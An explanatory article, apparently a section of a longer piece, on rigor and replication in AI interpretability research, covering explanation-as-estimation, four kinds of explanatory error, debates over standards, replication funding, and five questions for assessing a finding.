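*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls tests against random networks a low bar and proposes a broader change, which is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The analyst decides in advance which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation to allow and how to measure errors, and then looks for the explanation with the smallest average error. This can be written as

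$$\hat{E}=\underset{E\in\mathcal{E}}{\arg\min}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\Big[D\big(q(E),\,q(N)\big)\Big]$$

Here $N$ is the network, $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of allowed explanations, and $q$ is a question, such as what the output would be after a certain ablation. The distribution $\mu$ determines how often each question is asked, and $D$ measures how far the explanation's answer is from the network's. For the IOI circuit, $\mathcal{E}$ contains sets of attention heads, and $D$ could be the gap between the circuit's logit difference and the model's. Teams that use different ablations have chosen different distributions $\mu$.

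The researchers distinguish four ways an explanation can go wrong, and all four have already come up in other cases:

| Problem | In terms of the formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Another sample of questions gives a different $\hat{E}$ | Circuits from redrawn prompts had a mean overlap of only 0.561 |
| Poor fit | Even the best allowed explanation has a large error | A linear probe for black and white Othello discs was at most 75% accurate |
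| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations have the same smallest error | A small XOR network had about 45,500 perfect explanations |
| Mismatch with the claim | The questions are not about what the analyst claims | A measure of in-context learning mostly tracked copying |

Collecting more data and stating the uncertainty help with estimation error. For IOI, stating the uncertainty would have meant reporting the spread between sentences alongside the 87%. Comparisons with random networks help with many mismatches. None of these solves non-identifiability, which the researchers consider the deepest problem. They recommend restricting the allowed explanations when the analyst has only observed the network, and using more targeted interventions when several pathways in the network each produce the behaviour.

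### Objections to common standards

A checklist can make weak work look rigorous. The coset account would have passed a checklist that asked whether the researchers had intervened on the network and whether the results matched their predictions. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that passing an audit should only increase confidence in a study, not certify it. A better checklist would ask whether a rival explanation predicted something different, but answering that takes judgement, and an auditor from outside the field might not know the rival explanations.

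Others worry that it is too early for standards. Lan and colleagues answer that general techniques such as activation patching will last, and that the community can revise minimal guidelines at any time. The history of patching partly supports the critics, since an early guideline might well have required random noise, which Zhang and Nanda soon advised against. Revision would have fixed this, provided that someone was maintaining the guideline.

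Researchers need an incentive to do replications. Lan and colleagues hope that researchers will contribute to their platform if it gives them a public record of their reviews and partial results, much as programmers build a reputation on GitHub. They say they have not yet recruited the active users it needs. Second Look pays fellows. Its founder decided against relying on volunteers or bounties because the incentives are too weak and computing alone can cost thousands of dollars. BlueDot has made 77 small grants, mostly for computing, worth just over $50,000 in total. Some of them paid for replications of safety research.

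Some obstacles to replication remain even with funding. Second Look and the Redwood researcher both found that writing up a replication could take longer than the technical work. The Redwood researcher spent 22 to 24 of about 28 hours on the report. Replications are also less informative when the AI models doing them have already been exposed to the original paper, as AI agents have been to the IOI circuit paper.

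### What to ask of a finding

A finding that also turns up in random networks needs no further questions. For the rest, these five are in rough order of how much a good answer should add to a reader's confidence:

1. **Has another team retested it on the same weights?** This catches mistakes in the original work. It is common for famous open models such as GPT-2 small, and impossible for outsiders with closed models such as Claude.
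2. **Does it hold for other seeds?** Researchers often check this in toy networks, where they can train a hundred at a time. It is much less common in language models, which are expensive to retrain.
3. **Does a different method give the same answer?** This is fairly common for well-known circuits, although a later team usually does it, often with some of the same software.
4. **Has anyone tested it against the best rival explanation?** This is rare. The experiments on addition modulo 53 are a good example, as is Yin and Steinhardt's comparison of induction heads with function-vector heads.
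5. **Did it correctly predict what the network would do on new kinds of input?** This is also rare, especially when the researchers must commit to the prediction beforehand. One example is the test in which Wang's team repeated both names in IOI sentences.
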